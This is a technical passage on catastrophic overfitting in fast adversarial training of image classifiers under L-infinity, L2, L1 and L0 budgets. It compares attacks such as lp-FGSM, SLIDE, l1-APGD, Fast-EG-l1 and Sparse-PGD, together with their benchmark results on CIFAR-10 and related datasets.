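The Lp norm of a perturbation δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). To find the best single step, suppose again that the loss is linear with gradient g, and maximize gᵀδ over all perturbations of Lp norm at most ε. Hölder's inequality gives an upper limit:

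gᵀδ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The two sides are equal when each δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and |δᵢ|ᵖ is proportional to |gᵢ|^q. Scaling this perturbation to norm ε gives the step that Mehouachi and Jabari call lp-FGSM:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 it is 1, so each coordinate moves in proportion to its gradient, as in the L2 step. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero and the step approaches that of FGSM, which moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by ε.

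The next table shows the transition for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255. The middle column compares two coordinates, one with a gradient a thousand times smaller than the other's. The last column gives the step's greatest possible L2 length, which is ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p) for an input with d values. The step reaches this length when all the gradients are equal in magnitude.

| p | Movement of the small-gradient coordinate relative to the other | Greatest L2 length |
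|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| infinity | 1 | 1.74 |

Raising p at a fixed ε therefore moves coordinates that hardly affect the loss and also makes the whole perturbation longer. An experiment that changes only p cannot separate these two effects.

The L2 and L-infinity steps also respond differently to small changes in the gradient. If a coordinate's gradient passes through zero, FGSM switches that coordinate from −ε to ε. An L2 step changes smoothly, as long as the other gradients are not all zero. Mehouachi and Jabari use this smoothness to analyse an attack that repeats the L2 step, recomputing the gradient each time. For a locally convex loss, the repeated steps converge to the worst perturbation if 2ε‖H‖/‖g‖ is below 1, where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature within the budget. This quantity grows with ε, so the guarantee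 eventually fails under L2 as well.

### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari propose that collapse arises when a gradient concentrated in a few coordinates meets a norm that moves every coordinate equally. To measure concentration, they borrow the participation ratio from quantum mechanics, where it describes how widely an electron's state is spread. They use two versions:

PR = (Σgᵢ²)² / Σgᵢ⁴

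PR₁ = (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²

Both equal d when all coordinates have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero. The angle θ between the L2 and L-infinity steps satisfies cos θ = √(PR₁/d).

Their other measure, the entropy gap, uses each coordinate's share of the total, ρᵢ = |gᵢ| / Σ|gⱼ|:

ΔH = −(1/d) Σ log ρᵢ + Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ

The gap is zero when all shares are equal, and positive otherwise. It is very sensitive to tiny coordinates and becomes infinite if one is zero, so the algorithm adds a small constant to the absolute value of each gradient coordinate.

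The gradient (5, −4, 4, 3) is spread out, while (13, −1, 1, 1) is concentrated. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, but the squares add up to 66 and 172. PR₁ is therefore 256/66 = 3.88 for the spread-out gradient and 256/172 = 1.49 for the concentrated one.

| Measure | (5, −4, 4, 3) | (13, −1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PR₁ | 3.88 | 1.49 |
| PR | 3.58 | 1.04 |
| Angle between L2 and L-infinity steps | 10° | 52° |
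| Entropy gap, with natural logarithms | 0.03 | 1.44 |

For both gradients, FGSM takes a step of length 2ε, with a predicted rise in loss of 16ε. But for the concentrated gradient, the three small coordinates account for three quarters of the step's squared length and only 3/16 of the rise. An L2 step of the same length would have a predicted rise of about 26ε. FGSM therefore incurs much of the error of a long step for little extra rise in loss, which makes the proposed mechanism plausible.

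During CIFAR-10 training, both participation ratios fell sharply when the network collapsed. This does not show that concentration caused the collapse, because a newly irregular loss surface could also produce concentrated gradients. The entropy gap fell too, which is surprising because the more concentrated gradient in the table has the larger gap. The participation ratios and the entropy gap can fall together if the largest coordinates stand out more while the smallest become less extreme.

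*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) links collapse to the size of the gradient instead. In its experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, training on images with large gradient norms collapsed first as the attack step grew. Size is separate from concentration, because multiplying a gradient by ten changes neither its participation ratio nor its entropy gap.

### Where collapse begins

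Mehouachi and Jabari tested fixed values of p at ε = 8/255 in 30-epoch runs on three datasets, and measured robustness with a 50-step L-infinity attack regardless of p. Training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but gave only 20–40% robust accuracy. This is expected, because the Lp ball leaves much of the L-infinity ball of the same radius uncovered. On CIFAR-10, training began to collapse at a p of about 16 to 32. CIFAR-100 training failed at p = 16 and above, while SVHN training stayed stable at higher values than CIFAR-10 training did.

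Perturbation length predicts two of these three results. Plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 works up to a length of 1.30, and the greatest lengths are 1.05 at p = 16 and 1.35 at p = 32. On CIFAR-100, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM training worked at 5/255 and collapsed at 6/255, which are lengths of 1.09 and 1.30. That is close to the length of 1.05 at which the fixed-p runs began to fail.

SVHN does not fit the length explanation. FGSM training there works only up to about 4/255, a length of 0.87, so if length alone mattered, collapse would begin at a p of about 12, earlier than on CIFAR-10. Mehouachi and Jabari observed a higher tolerance, which suggests that the direction of the step also matters. N-FGSM can avoid collapse with perturbations longer than those of FGSM, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues cite as another problem for the length explanation.

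### Choosing p for each image

Since no fixed p worked well on every dataset, Mehouachi and Jabari choose one for each image with this formula:

q = 1 + [cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1] / ΔH

Setting β to zero gives the L-infinity step, and a larger β turns the step towards the L2 direction. The formula is meant to lower p when a gradient is concentrated, but it does not always do so. With β = 0.1, p is about 12 for the spread-out gradient in the example and about 14 for the concentrated one, because the entropy gap in the denominator also grows with concentration. The method works as intended only if the gap stays small enough. This may have been the case in the paper's training runs, where the gap fell at collapse.

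The adaptive method was stable in their main experiments, including 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 16/255. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a 30-epoch run gave 37.16% robust accuracy under a 50-step attack, against 25.11% for N-FGSM. The lead was much smaller under AutoAttack, at 25.89% against 22.50%. Accuracy on unaltered images differs between the two comparisons, so they probably come from different runs, but the AutoAttack result is more reliable. On ImageNet at 6/255, fine-tuning a pretrained network gave 19.79% for the adaptive method, 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM.

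The most informative test uses the shared protocol of Pan and Yao, which trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at 8/255 with three seeds. Mehouachi and Jabari also tried adding a noisy start, which begins the attack at a random point, and a consistency term, which penalizes the model for giving different outputs at that point and at the adversarial image. Both are common in other fast methods. As a control, they combined both with the ordinary FGSM step.

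| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive lp-FGSM | 46.77 ± 0.14% | 1.02 |
| FGSM with noisy start and consistency term | 45.96 ± 5.85% | 1.40 |
| Adaptive lp-FGSM with noisy start and consistency term | 49.62 ± 0.18% | 1.42 |

The 49.62% result is within half a point of the best single-step method in the original benchmark, which scored 50.10%. Pan later reached 50.45%. Most of the adaptive step's lead over the control comes from one control seed, for which validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The best checkpoint before that drop scored 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two control runs averaged 49.34%, so compared with runs that didn't collapse, the adaptive step added only about 0.3 points of robust accuracy and about three points on unaltered images.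 It may mainly improve stability, but one collapse in three control runs against none in three adaptive runs is too little evidence to establish a difference.

Training with the adaptive step can also collapse, as it did late in the run on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04 and neither addition. The reported 24.27% accuracy under AutoAttack comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for that dataset.

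## L1 budgets: collapse even with ten attack steps

Ten-step training has been stable in almost every reported L-infinity experiment, but under an L1 budget it can collapse if each step changes too few coordinates. Jiang, Liu and colleagues avoided collapse with a single step by spreading that step over more of the image (*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). Under L1, the kind of perturbation seems to matter more than the number of attack steps.

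### Sparse and dense perturbations

An L1 budget limits the total change to an image. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 12, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An attacker could use all of it on a sparse perturbation that moves twelve values from 0 to 1, or on a dense one that changes all 3,072 values by about 1/255 each. A training attack that produces only one kind leaves most of the allowed perturbations unexplored.

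The steepest L1 step changes only one coordinate. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found PGD with this step highly inefficient. Ten such steps can change at most ten values by at most 1 each, so they cannot use up a radius of 12. Their alternative, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), moves the k% of coordinates with the largest absolute gradients, all by the same amount, and then projects back into the L1 ball. It skips any coordinate already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range.

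The perturbation depends heavily on k. The next table assumes the attack divides a radius of 12 equally among the coordinates it moves.

| k | Coordinates moved | Change to each | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 154 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 614 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 3,072 | 0.004 | 0.22 |

Tramèr and Boneh moved several coordinates at once for efficiency. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found a second justification in the pixel limits. The attacker's real budget is only the part of the L1 ball where every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, and in that region no coordinate can absorb a movement of 12. Let zᵢ be the room that coordinate i has in the direction that raises the loss, which is 1 − xᵢ if its gradient is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. With the coordinates sorted from the largest absolute gradient to the smallest, the best step for a linear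 loss is:

δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(0, min(zᵢ, ε − z₁ − … − zᵢ₋₁))

Each coordinate moves to its limit in turn until the total reaches ε. For example, with the input (0.95, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the gradient (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1) and ε = 1, the first coordinate rises by 0.05, the second falls by 0.5 and the third rises by the remaining 0.45, for a predicted gain of 0.43. Moving only the first coordinate by 1 and then clipping it to the valid range would give a predicted gain of only 0.045.

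Croce and Hein also calculated how many coordinates this step changes on average if pixel values are uniformly distributed. Their lower bound is (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, or 18.5 at a radius of 12, and the numerical value is 24.67. A coordinate can move by 0.5 on average, so using up the radius of 12 takes about 24 coordinates. The other 0.67 arises because the last coordinate usually has room left over. SLIDE's default of k = 1%, or 31 coordinates, is therefore close to the number the steepest step changes, while 5% and 20% change many more.

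The pixel limits affect the projection too. Earlier attacks projected into the L1 ball and then clipped to the valid range, which wastes part of the budget. If an attack in the same example has raised the first coordinate by 1 and lowered the second by 0.6, projecting into the ball shortens these movements to 0.7 and 0.3. Clipping then cuts the first to 0.05, so the perturbation uses only 0.35 of the radius. The exact projection allows 0.05 and 0.5, a total of 0.55. In Croce and Hein's simulations, projecting before clipping wasted the most budget for steps that moved fewer than about 50 coordinates, such as SLIDE's, which move 31.

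### The ten-step collapse

Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten-step SLIDE at k = 1% and a radius of 12. At first the network resisted both SLIDE and a stronger 100-step attack. Around iteration 4,000 (about the tenth epoch, if the batch size was the common 128), its accuracy under the stronger attack fell close to zero on both training and test images, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. This run shows all four marks of collapse, making it a much clearer multi-step case than any under L-infinity.

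Overly long steps are an unlikely cause of the collapse. When Croce and Hein used SLIDE for evaluation at this radius, its steps had an L1 length of 3.06. If they trained with the same setting, each step moved 31 coordinates by about 0.1, for an L2 length of 0.55. Plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 can use single steps with more than twice that L2 length without collapsing. However, each of the 31 coordinates would still have moved far, by about 25/255 per step.

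Raising k to 5% prevented the collapse, but the network reached only about 50% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein attribute this to the weakness of the denser attack. Their tests of SLIDE on trained networks at least partly support this explanation. The table gives the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks under a single 100-step run at a radius of 12, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Rice and colleagues trained the first network under an L2 budget. Croce and Hein trained the second under an L1 budget with their own attack, l1-APGD, which appears in the last row.

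| Attack | L2-trained network | L1-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, k = 0.1% | 47.0% | 74.5% |
| SLIDE, k = 0.3% | 37.6% | 70.1% |
| SLIDE, k = 1% | 32.3% | 66.6% |
| SLIDE, k = 3% | 45.2% | 64.4% |
| SLIDE, k = 10% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| l1-APGD | 27.1% | 61.3% |

No single value of k is best for both networks, and SLIDE becomes much weaker against the L2-trained one as k rises above 1%. Anyone using a fixed k must therefore choose between an attack that is strong now and one that is safe to train with.

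l1-APGD avoids the choice by starting dense and becoming sparser. Like SLIDE, it moves the coordinates with the largest absolute gradients by equal amounts, but it differs in three ways:

1. It changes the number of coordinates as it goes. The first step moves 20% of them in an evaluation, or 5% in training. The attack then regularly checks how many coordinates its best perturbation so far has changed, and divides that number by 1.5 to set the size of the next steps. If the best perturbation changes 150 coordinates, the next step moves 100.
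2. It adapts its step length, which starts at ε. The length shrinks by a factor of 1.5 when the number of coordinates has stopped falling, down to a minimum of ε/10. When the number is still falling, the attack returns to full-length steps and restarts from its best perturbation.
3. It uses the exact projection.

By the end of a long run, the attack steps change about 2ε coordinates on average, close to the theoretically calculated number, although the algorithm does not set that number as a target.

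Ten-step training with l1-APGD did not collapse. The resulting network correctly classified 59.7% of inputs under all of five other attacks, compared with 51.8% for the best earlier network Croce and Hein tested. SLIDE at a fixed 5% did not collapse either, so the dense start may be enough for stability, and the later narrowing may account for the extra robustness. The gap of almost ten points may also have other causes. The final l1-APGD network trained for 100 epochs, while the curves comparing the two training attacks cover only 30. Croce and Hein also do not report variation between seeds.

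They also built an L1 version of AutoAttack. It runs l1-APGD five times with each of two losses, along with the L1 version of FAB and a modified Square Attack. l1-APGD spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε, and the rest at the true budget. The l1-APGD network's accuracy was 60.3% under the ensemble, slightly higher than under the five other attacks combined, so the network may be overfitting a little to its training attack. Two earlier networks with reported L1 accuracies of 53.0% and 54.0% had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.8% under the ensemble.

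### Step count against coverage

Tramèr and Boneh ran into a similar problem two years earlier, before Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In a footnote, they say that training with a constant k made the network overfit and "fail to achieve general robustness". They fixed this by drawing k at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack. They also increased the number of steps from ten to twenty because the ten-step attack was too weak. Their results do not show the effect of each change separately.

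Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, show that using more attack steps in training is not enough to make a network robust to L1 attacks. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a 50-step L1 attack that changed 5 to 20 coordinates per step, with the number again drawn at random. The network kept 69.1% accuracy under a 100-step version of the same attack with ten restarts, only four points below its accuracy on unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients, and to 7.9% under all L1 attacks together. The network therefore shows the second and third marks of collapse, but without a training curve we can't tell whether it was ever robust.

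The table orders these experiments by how many coordinates each step moves. The radius is 12 except in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, where it is about 7.8, so their accuracy is not directly comparable.

| Training attack | Steps | Coordinates moved per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 50 | 5 to 20 | 7.9% |
| SLIDE, k = 1% | 10 | 31 | near 0% after collapse |
| SLIDE, k = 5% | 10 | 154 | about 50% |
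| l1-APGD | 10 | 154 at first, then adapted | 59.7% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 20 | 15 to 614 | 66.2% |

The number of coordinates predicts the outcome better than the number of steps, which does not predict it at all, since the attack with the most steps is among the failures. This favours the explanation of Jiang and colleagues, who blame sparsity itself. They argue that an attack that moves only the top coordinates is strongly biased towards sparse perturbations, and that a network that overfits to them becomes vulnerable to denser ones. Croce and Hein suspect instead that standard L1 attacks produce perturbations of nearly the same sparsity every time, so that training never covers the whole budget. If variety mattered most, the random choice between 5 and 20 coordinates should have helped and the fixed choice of 154 should have failed, but the opposite happened. However, the experiments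 used different networks, radii and training schedules, and an experiment that varied only the number of coordinates and the number of steps would be much more convincing.

The Pointwise attack looks for perturbations that change few pixels, and it defeated a network trained on sparse perturbations. This is also some evidence against the view that only dense perturbations are dangerous. There must have been sparse adversarial inputs that the 50-step attack did not find, even with restarts. Gradient masking would explain this better than a lack of dense training examples, although the two could occur together.

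The perturbation's L2 length is another possible factor. At a fixed L1 radius, spreading a perturbation over more coordinates makes it shorter in L2. If the whole radius is divided equally, the length is 2.2 at k = 1%, which is above the point where one-step L2 and L-infinity training collapse, and 0.97 at k = 5%, which is below it. But PGD-10 training under L-infinity is stable with perturbations longer than 2.2, so length alone should not cause a ten-step attack to fail.

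### A single step along the gradient

Jiang and colleagues' method, Fast-EG-l1, does not select coordinates at all. It takes an L2 step, in proportion to the gradient, and projects the result into an L1 ball:

δ ← Π(δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂)

Here Π is the projection, and the recommended step length α is √ε, or about 3.46 at a radius of 12. This is also the greatest L2 length a perturbation in the budget can have, because no pixel value can change by more than 1, so the sum of the squared changes cannot exceed the sum of the absolute changes. The training radius is larger than the evaluation radius, usually twice as large.

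The projection makes the step sparser, because it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets the smallest changes to zero. With a larger ball, it subtracts less and leaves more coordinates changed. If the gradient values followed a normal distribution, a step from the unaltered image would change about 430 coordinates after projection into a ball of radius 12 and about 770 at a radius of 24. Real gradients are usually more concentrated, so the true numbers are probably lower, but they could still be far above SLIDE's 31.

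The size of the training ball turned out to be important on CIFAR-10:

| Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at radius 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 18 | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 24 | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 30 | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 36 | 70.05% | 48.10% |

A larger training radius normally lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it does so from 18 upwards. Between 12 and 18, however, accuracy on unaltered images rises by about nine points and robust accuracy by about eleven. A training attack that was too weak would explain the low robust accuracy at 12 but not the low accuracy on unaltered images, so training at that radius may have been unstable. Doubling the radius makes the attack denser but also gives it more room to raise the loss, so the ablation does not isolate density as the cause of the improvement.

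### How L-infinity remedies fare

Jiang and colleagues conclude that L1 training is more likely to collapse than L2 or L-infinity training. They compared Fast-EG-l1 with fast methods developed mainly for L-infinity and with multi-step training on AutoPGD, the attack family that includes l1-APGD. The table shows accuracies under AutoAttack and times for CIFAR-10. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

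| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 12 | CIFAR-100, radius 6 | ImageNet-100, radius 72 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 55.77% | 42.18% | – | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 38.03% | 46.74% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 36.46% | 45.82% | 1.01 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 35.79% | 30.28% | 0.65 |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 33.19% | – | 1.52 |
| FGSM with random start | 36.29% | 33.23% | 36.64% | 0.76 |

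GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty for misaligned gradients, reliably prevents collapse under L-infinity, but here it took twice as long as FGSM with a random start and gave practically the same accuracy. This could mean that a lack of local linearity does not cause the collapse under L1, or that the penalty measures linearity at the wrong points. A point drawn uniformly from an L1 ball is almost always dense, with a typical L2 length of only 0.3 at a radius of 12. If the L1 version of the penalty uses such points, it is a poor measure of how the loss behaves along a sparse perturbation seven times as long.

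With its stronger noise, N-FGSM scored about eight points higher than FGSM on CIFAR-10 but six points lower on ImageNet-100, so its advantage does not carry over reliably either. None of these scores is near zero, but the models could still have collapsed, since the scores may come from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

Training curves in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) show single-step collapse. In the 100-epoch runs, FGSM with a random start collapsed early under an L1 budget of radius 12, and increasing the radius linearly from 0 to 12 during training only delayed the failure. NuAT, an earlier method by Sriramanan and other colleagues, also collapsed. It adds a loss term that measures how much the network's outputs change across a batch of images, using the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values)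 to encourage the attack to produce varied perturbations within the batch.

Combining NuAT with the gradually increasing radius prevented collapse. Neither change was enough alone, so neither more varied perturbations nor an easier start guarantees stability. The combined method also uses a one-step attack that respects the pixel limits, moving the coordinates with the largest gradients to 0 or 1 in turn. This step is sparse, changing roughly 25 coordinates on average if pixel values are uniform, yet training remained stable. This is the clearest exception to the idea that sparse training perturbations always lead to collapse, apparently because a suitable loss and schedule can compensate for them.

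NuAT did well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, which seems to conflict with its collapse here. Different schedules or checkpoint choices could explain this. Fast-EG-l1 beats NuAT by only 0.9 to 1.9 points, and its larger advantage is that it needs a third less training time on CIFAR-10.

Multi-step training still gives the best accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AutoPGD training scored 5.5 points higher than Fast-EG-l1 but took almost four times as much computation. One-step training can stay stable if the attack covers more of the budget, but extra steps help the attack find more damaging perturbations within that budget.

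*Sparse-PGD* (2024), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, still describes L1 training as slow to converge and unstable. Like Jiang and colleagues, it attributes this to the non-sparse perturbations that an L1 budget allows. L0 budgets exclude these perturbations, but Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, found that remedies from the other norms do not properly solve collapse there either.

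### Combining L1 with other budgets

Training on both L1 and L-infinity attacks exposes a network to sparse and dense perturbations. Croce and Hein do this in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), using one of the two attacks for each batch. They report that simply alternating between the attacks, or choosing one at random, works well when training from scratch. They aimed for robustness to several budgets at once, so they did not test whether the L-infinity batches help prevent L1 collapse.

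On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training that includes L-infinity attacks can make L1 attacks less reliable. In a network trained with L-infinity attacks of radius 0.3, Tramèr and Boneh found first-layer filters that respond only when a pixel value exceeds about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L-infinity attack of that radius cannot push them past the threshold. An L1 attack can, but the filter's gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so it doesn't show which pixels to change. Networks trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together learned the same kind of filter, even though their L1 and L2 attacks took 100 steps.

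Maini and colleagues saw this kind of masking develop during training. One of their methods trains on whichever of the three attacks raises the loss most. On MNIST they had to stop it after the fourth epoch, because further training made the network vulnerable to attacks that use no gradients. As in a collapse, the network became less robust without its training attacks revealing it, even though those attacks took 50 to 100 steps. But the decline may have been gradual, and the thresholds suggest a specific cause, namely a defence against L-infinity attacks that hides the gradients an L1 attack needs.

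## L0 budgets: attacks that change a few pixels

An L0 budget limits only the number of changed pixels. This excludes the dense perturbations that cause problems under L1, but training with a one-step attack still fails. Zhong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against an attacker who may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Robust accuracy was 0.0% after one-step training and 36.2% after 20-step training. They call the one-step failure catastrophic overfitting and attribute it to attacks on the wrong pixels, but it lacks the sudden switch that marks collapse under other norms.

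### Searching a budget that is not convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. L-infinity, L2 and L1 balls are convex, but an L0 budget is not. If one allowed perturbation changes 20 pixels at the top of an image and another changes 20 at the bottom, their average changes 40 and breaks the limit. (A pixel counts once however many of its three colour values change, so 20 pixels allow up to 60 changed values.)

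This shape causes problems for projected gradient descent. The L0 projection keeps the largest changes and resets all others to zero. Suppose the attacker may change only one pixel and has already changed one by 0.8. If each step adds 0.3 to a second, more damaging pixel, the projection erases that 0.3 every time, and the attack never switches to the second pixel. *Sparse-PGD* reports that PGD0, an earlier attack that projects after every gradient step, is very likely to get trapped at such local maxima.

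The attack that gives this paper its name avoids the trap by storing locations and values separately. It writes the perturbation as δ = p × m, where p holds a magnitude for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel the attack changes and a 0 elsewhere. Gradient steps cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, so the attack keeps a continuous score s for each pixel and puts the k highest-scoring pixels in the mask. With g as the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and σ as the sigmoid function, each iteration makes two updates:

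p ← p + α · sign(g), clipped to the valid pixel range

s ← s + β · v / ‖v‖₂, where v = g × p × σ′(s)

The product g × p estimates how much a pixel's stored magnitude would add to the loss. The score of a pixel outside the mask can therefore rise over several steps until that pixel replaces one inside the mask. The next table shows one update for an invented image with four grey pixels, where k is 1 and β is 0.5.

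| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Magnitude p | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient g | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| g × p | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Score after | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.44 |

The mask moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2. If β were below about 0.12, this step would not change the order of the scores, so the mask would stay on pixel 1. To keep the mask from getting stuck, the attack draws new random scores when it has not succeeded and the mask has stayed the same for three iterations.

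The two versions of Sparse-PGD differ in which pixels' magnitudes they update. The projected version updates only pixels in the mask, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version updates all pixels, so that a pixel already has a useful value when it enters the mask.

Most of the attack's strength comes from the scores and the random redraws. A network trained with Fast-EG-l1, the one-step L1 method, classified 49.4% of images correctly under PGD0 without restarts. Splitting the perturbation while still updating the mask directly weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random redraws lowered it further to 18.1%.

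### Sparse-AutoAttack and its blind spots

*Sparse-PGD* also introduces Sparse-AutoAttack, the standard evaluation for L0 robustness. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then a random search called Sparse-RS, with 10,000 iterations each. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Sparse-RS uses no gradients and instead repeatedly swaps some of the changed pixels for others chosen at random, sets the new ones to random extreme values, and keeps the swap only if it brings the attack closer to success.

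The random search is essential. The table shows the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 networks when an attack may change 20 pixels. TRADES is a training loss that sums the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the unaltered and perturbed images.

| Attack used in training | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
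|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| L1 (l1-APGD) | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| PGD0 | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, 20 steps | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, 20 steps, with TRADES | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The network trained with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD scores about 75% against 10,000 steps of the same attack, but less than half that against a random search. Even the multi-step models used as a reference for L0 robustness therefore have some gradient masking. *Sparse-PGD* attributes the masking to the non-convex budget, because projection often moves an update far from the gradient direction. Random search with only 20 iterations is too weak a training attack to produce a robust model.

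*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) combines the two approaches in a newer attack, which uses gradients to suggest pixels but accepts a change only if it brings the attack closer to success. On both networks trained with Sparse-PGD, pixels with a larger predicted effect tended to have a smaller real one. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, so it follows these misleading predictions. When the new attack also accepted every step, it left 87.2% of images unbroken on the TRADES network, compared with 58.0% when it checked the result first.

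That 58.0% accuracy is lower than the 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack on the same test images, and accuracy fell to 56.3% when both attacks were used. The network trained without TRADES had an accuracy of 35.2% under Sparse-AutoAttack, 34.8% under the new attack and 31.9% under both. The published L0 accuracies of these networks are therefore several points too high. An accuracy of 0.0% under Sparse-AutoAttack cannot be too high, because more attacks could not lower it.

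### The one-step failure

Zhong and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks for 100 epochs with a single step of Sparse-PGD from a random start. They let the training attack change up to 20, 40 or 120 pixels, and the test attack up to 20. All three networks had 0.0% robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack. With TRADES, one-step training reached 31.0%, half the score of the 20-step version.

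The network trained on 20-pixel attacks classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly but 90.4% of images perturbed by its one-step training attack, even though an attack should make images harder to classify. A likely reason is that the attack computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label, which the network can learn to use. Similarly, collapsed networks under L-infinity classify FGSM images about as accurately as unaltered ones.

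Two of the four marks of collapse are clearly present. Accuracy against the training attack is high, and accuracy against a stronger attack in the same budget is zero. Zhong and colleagues did not see the fourth mark, the abrupt change known from the other norms. Instead, accuracy on unaltered images fluctuated strongly throughout training.

The first mark is doubtful too, because they describe no earlier phase in which the one-step models resisted strong attacks. If there was none, the models failed to learn robustness rather than losing it. For their L1 experiments, Croce and Hein used a looser definition, which requires only that a model resist its training attack and fail completely against a stronger one. The L0 case meets that definition. The network trained with PGD0, a multi-step attack, nearly meets it too, scoring 56.0% under PGD0 and 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack.

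Remedies for catastrophic overfitting developed for other norms mostly do not help in L0 training. Zhong and colleagues tuned eight of them for one-step L0 training and tested the resulting models with Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Method | Main idea | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATTA | reuse perturbations from earlier epochs | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | penalize misaligned gradients | 0.0% |
| FLC Pool | remove high frequencies when the network shrinks its feature maps | 0.0% |
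| N-LAP | perturb the weights of each layer | 0.0% |
| N-AAER | penalize abnormal adversarial examples | 0.1% |
| Free training | reuse each gradient for the attack and the weights | 8.9% |
| Fast-BAT | treat attack and training as a two-level optimization | 14.1% |
| NuAT | penalize changes in the outputs, using the nuclear norm | 51.9% |

NuAT is the clear exception. Its penalty, like that of TRADES, discourages the network from responding differently to perturbed and unaltered images. GradAlign made no difference here or under L1. Curvature may still play a role, because GradAlign was designed for small changes to every pixel, whereas an L0 attack moves a few pixels across much of their range.

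### Wrong pixels or wrong values

A 20-pixel perturbation can have an L2 length of up to 7.7 (the square root of 60), far above the length of about 2 at which one-step L2 training collapses. Overshooting was therefore a plausible cause, as it is for FGSM. To check for it, Zhong and colleagues kept the same pixels in the one-step perturbations but multiplied every change by a factor between 0 and 1. The attack in this test changes 20 pixels in every case.

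| Fraction of the perturbation | Trained with 20 pixels | Trained with 40 pixels | Trained with 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered image) | 77.5% | 70.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% | 64.3% | 24.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.4% | 79.8% | 41.5% |
| 0.6 | 88.0% | 87.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 90.2% | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 1 | 90.4% | 89.6% | 67.6% |
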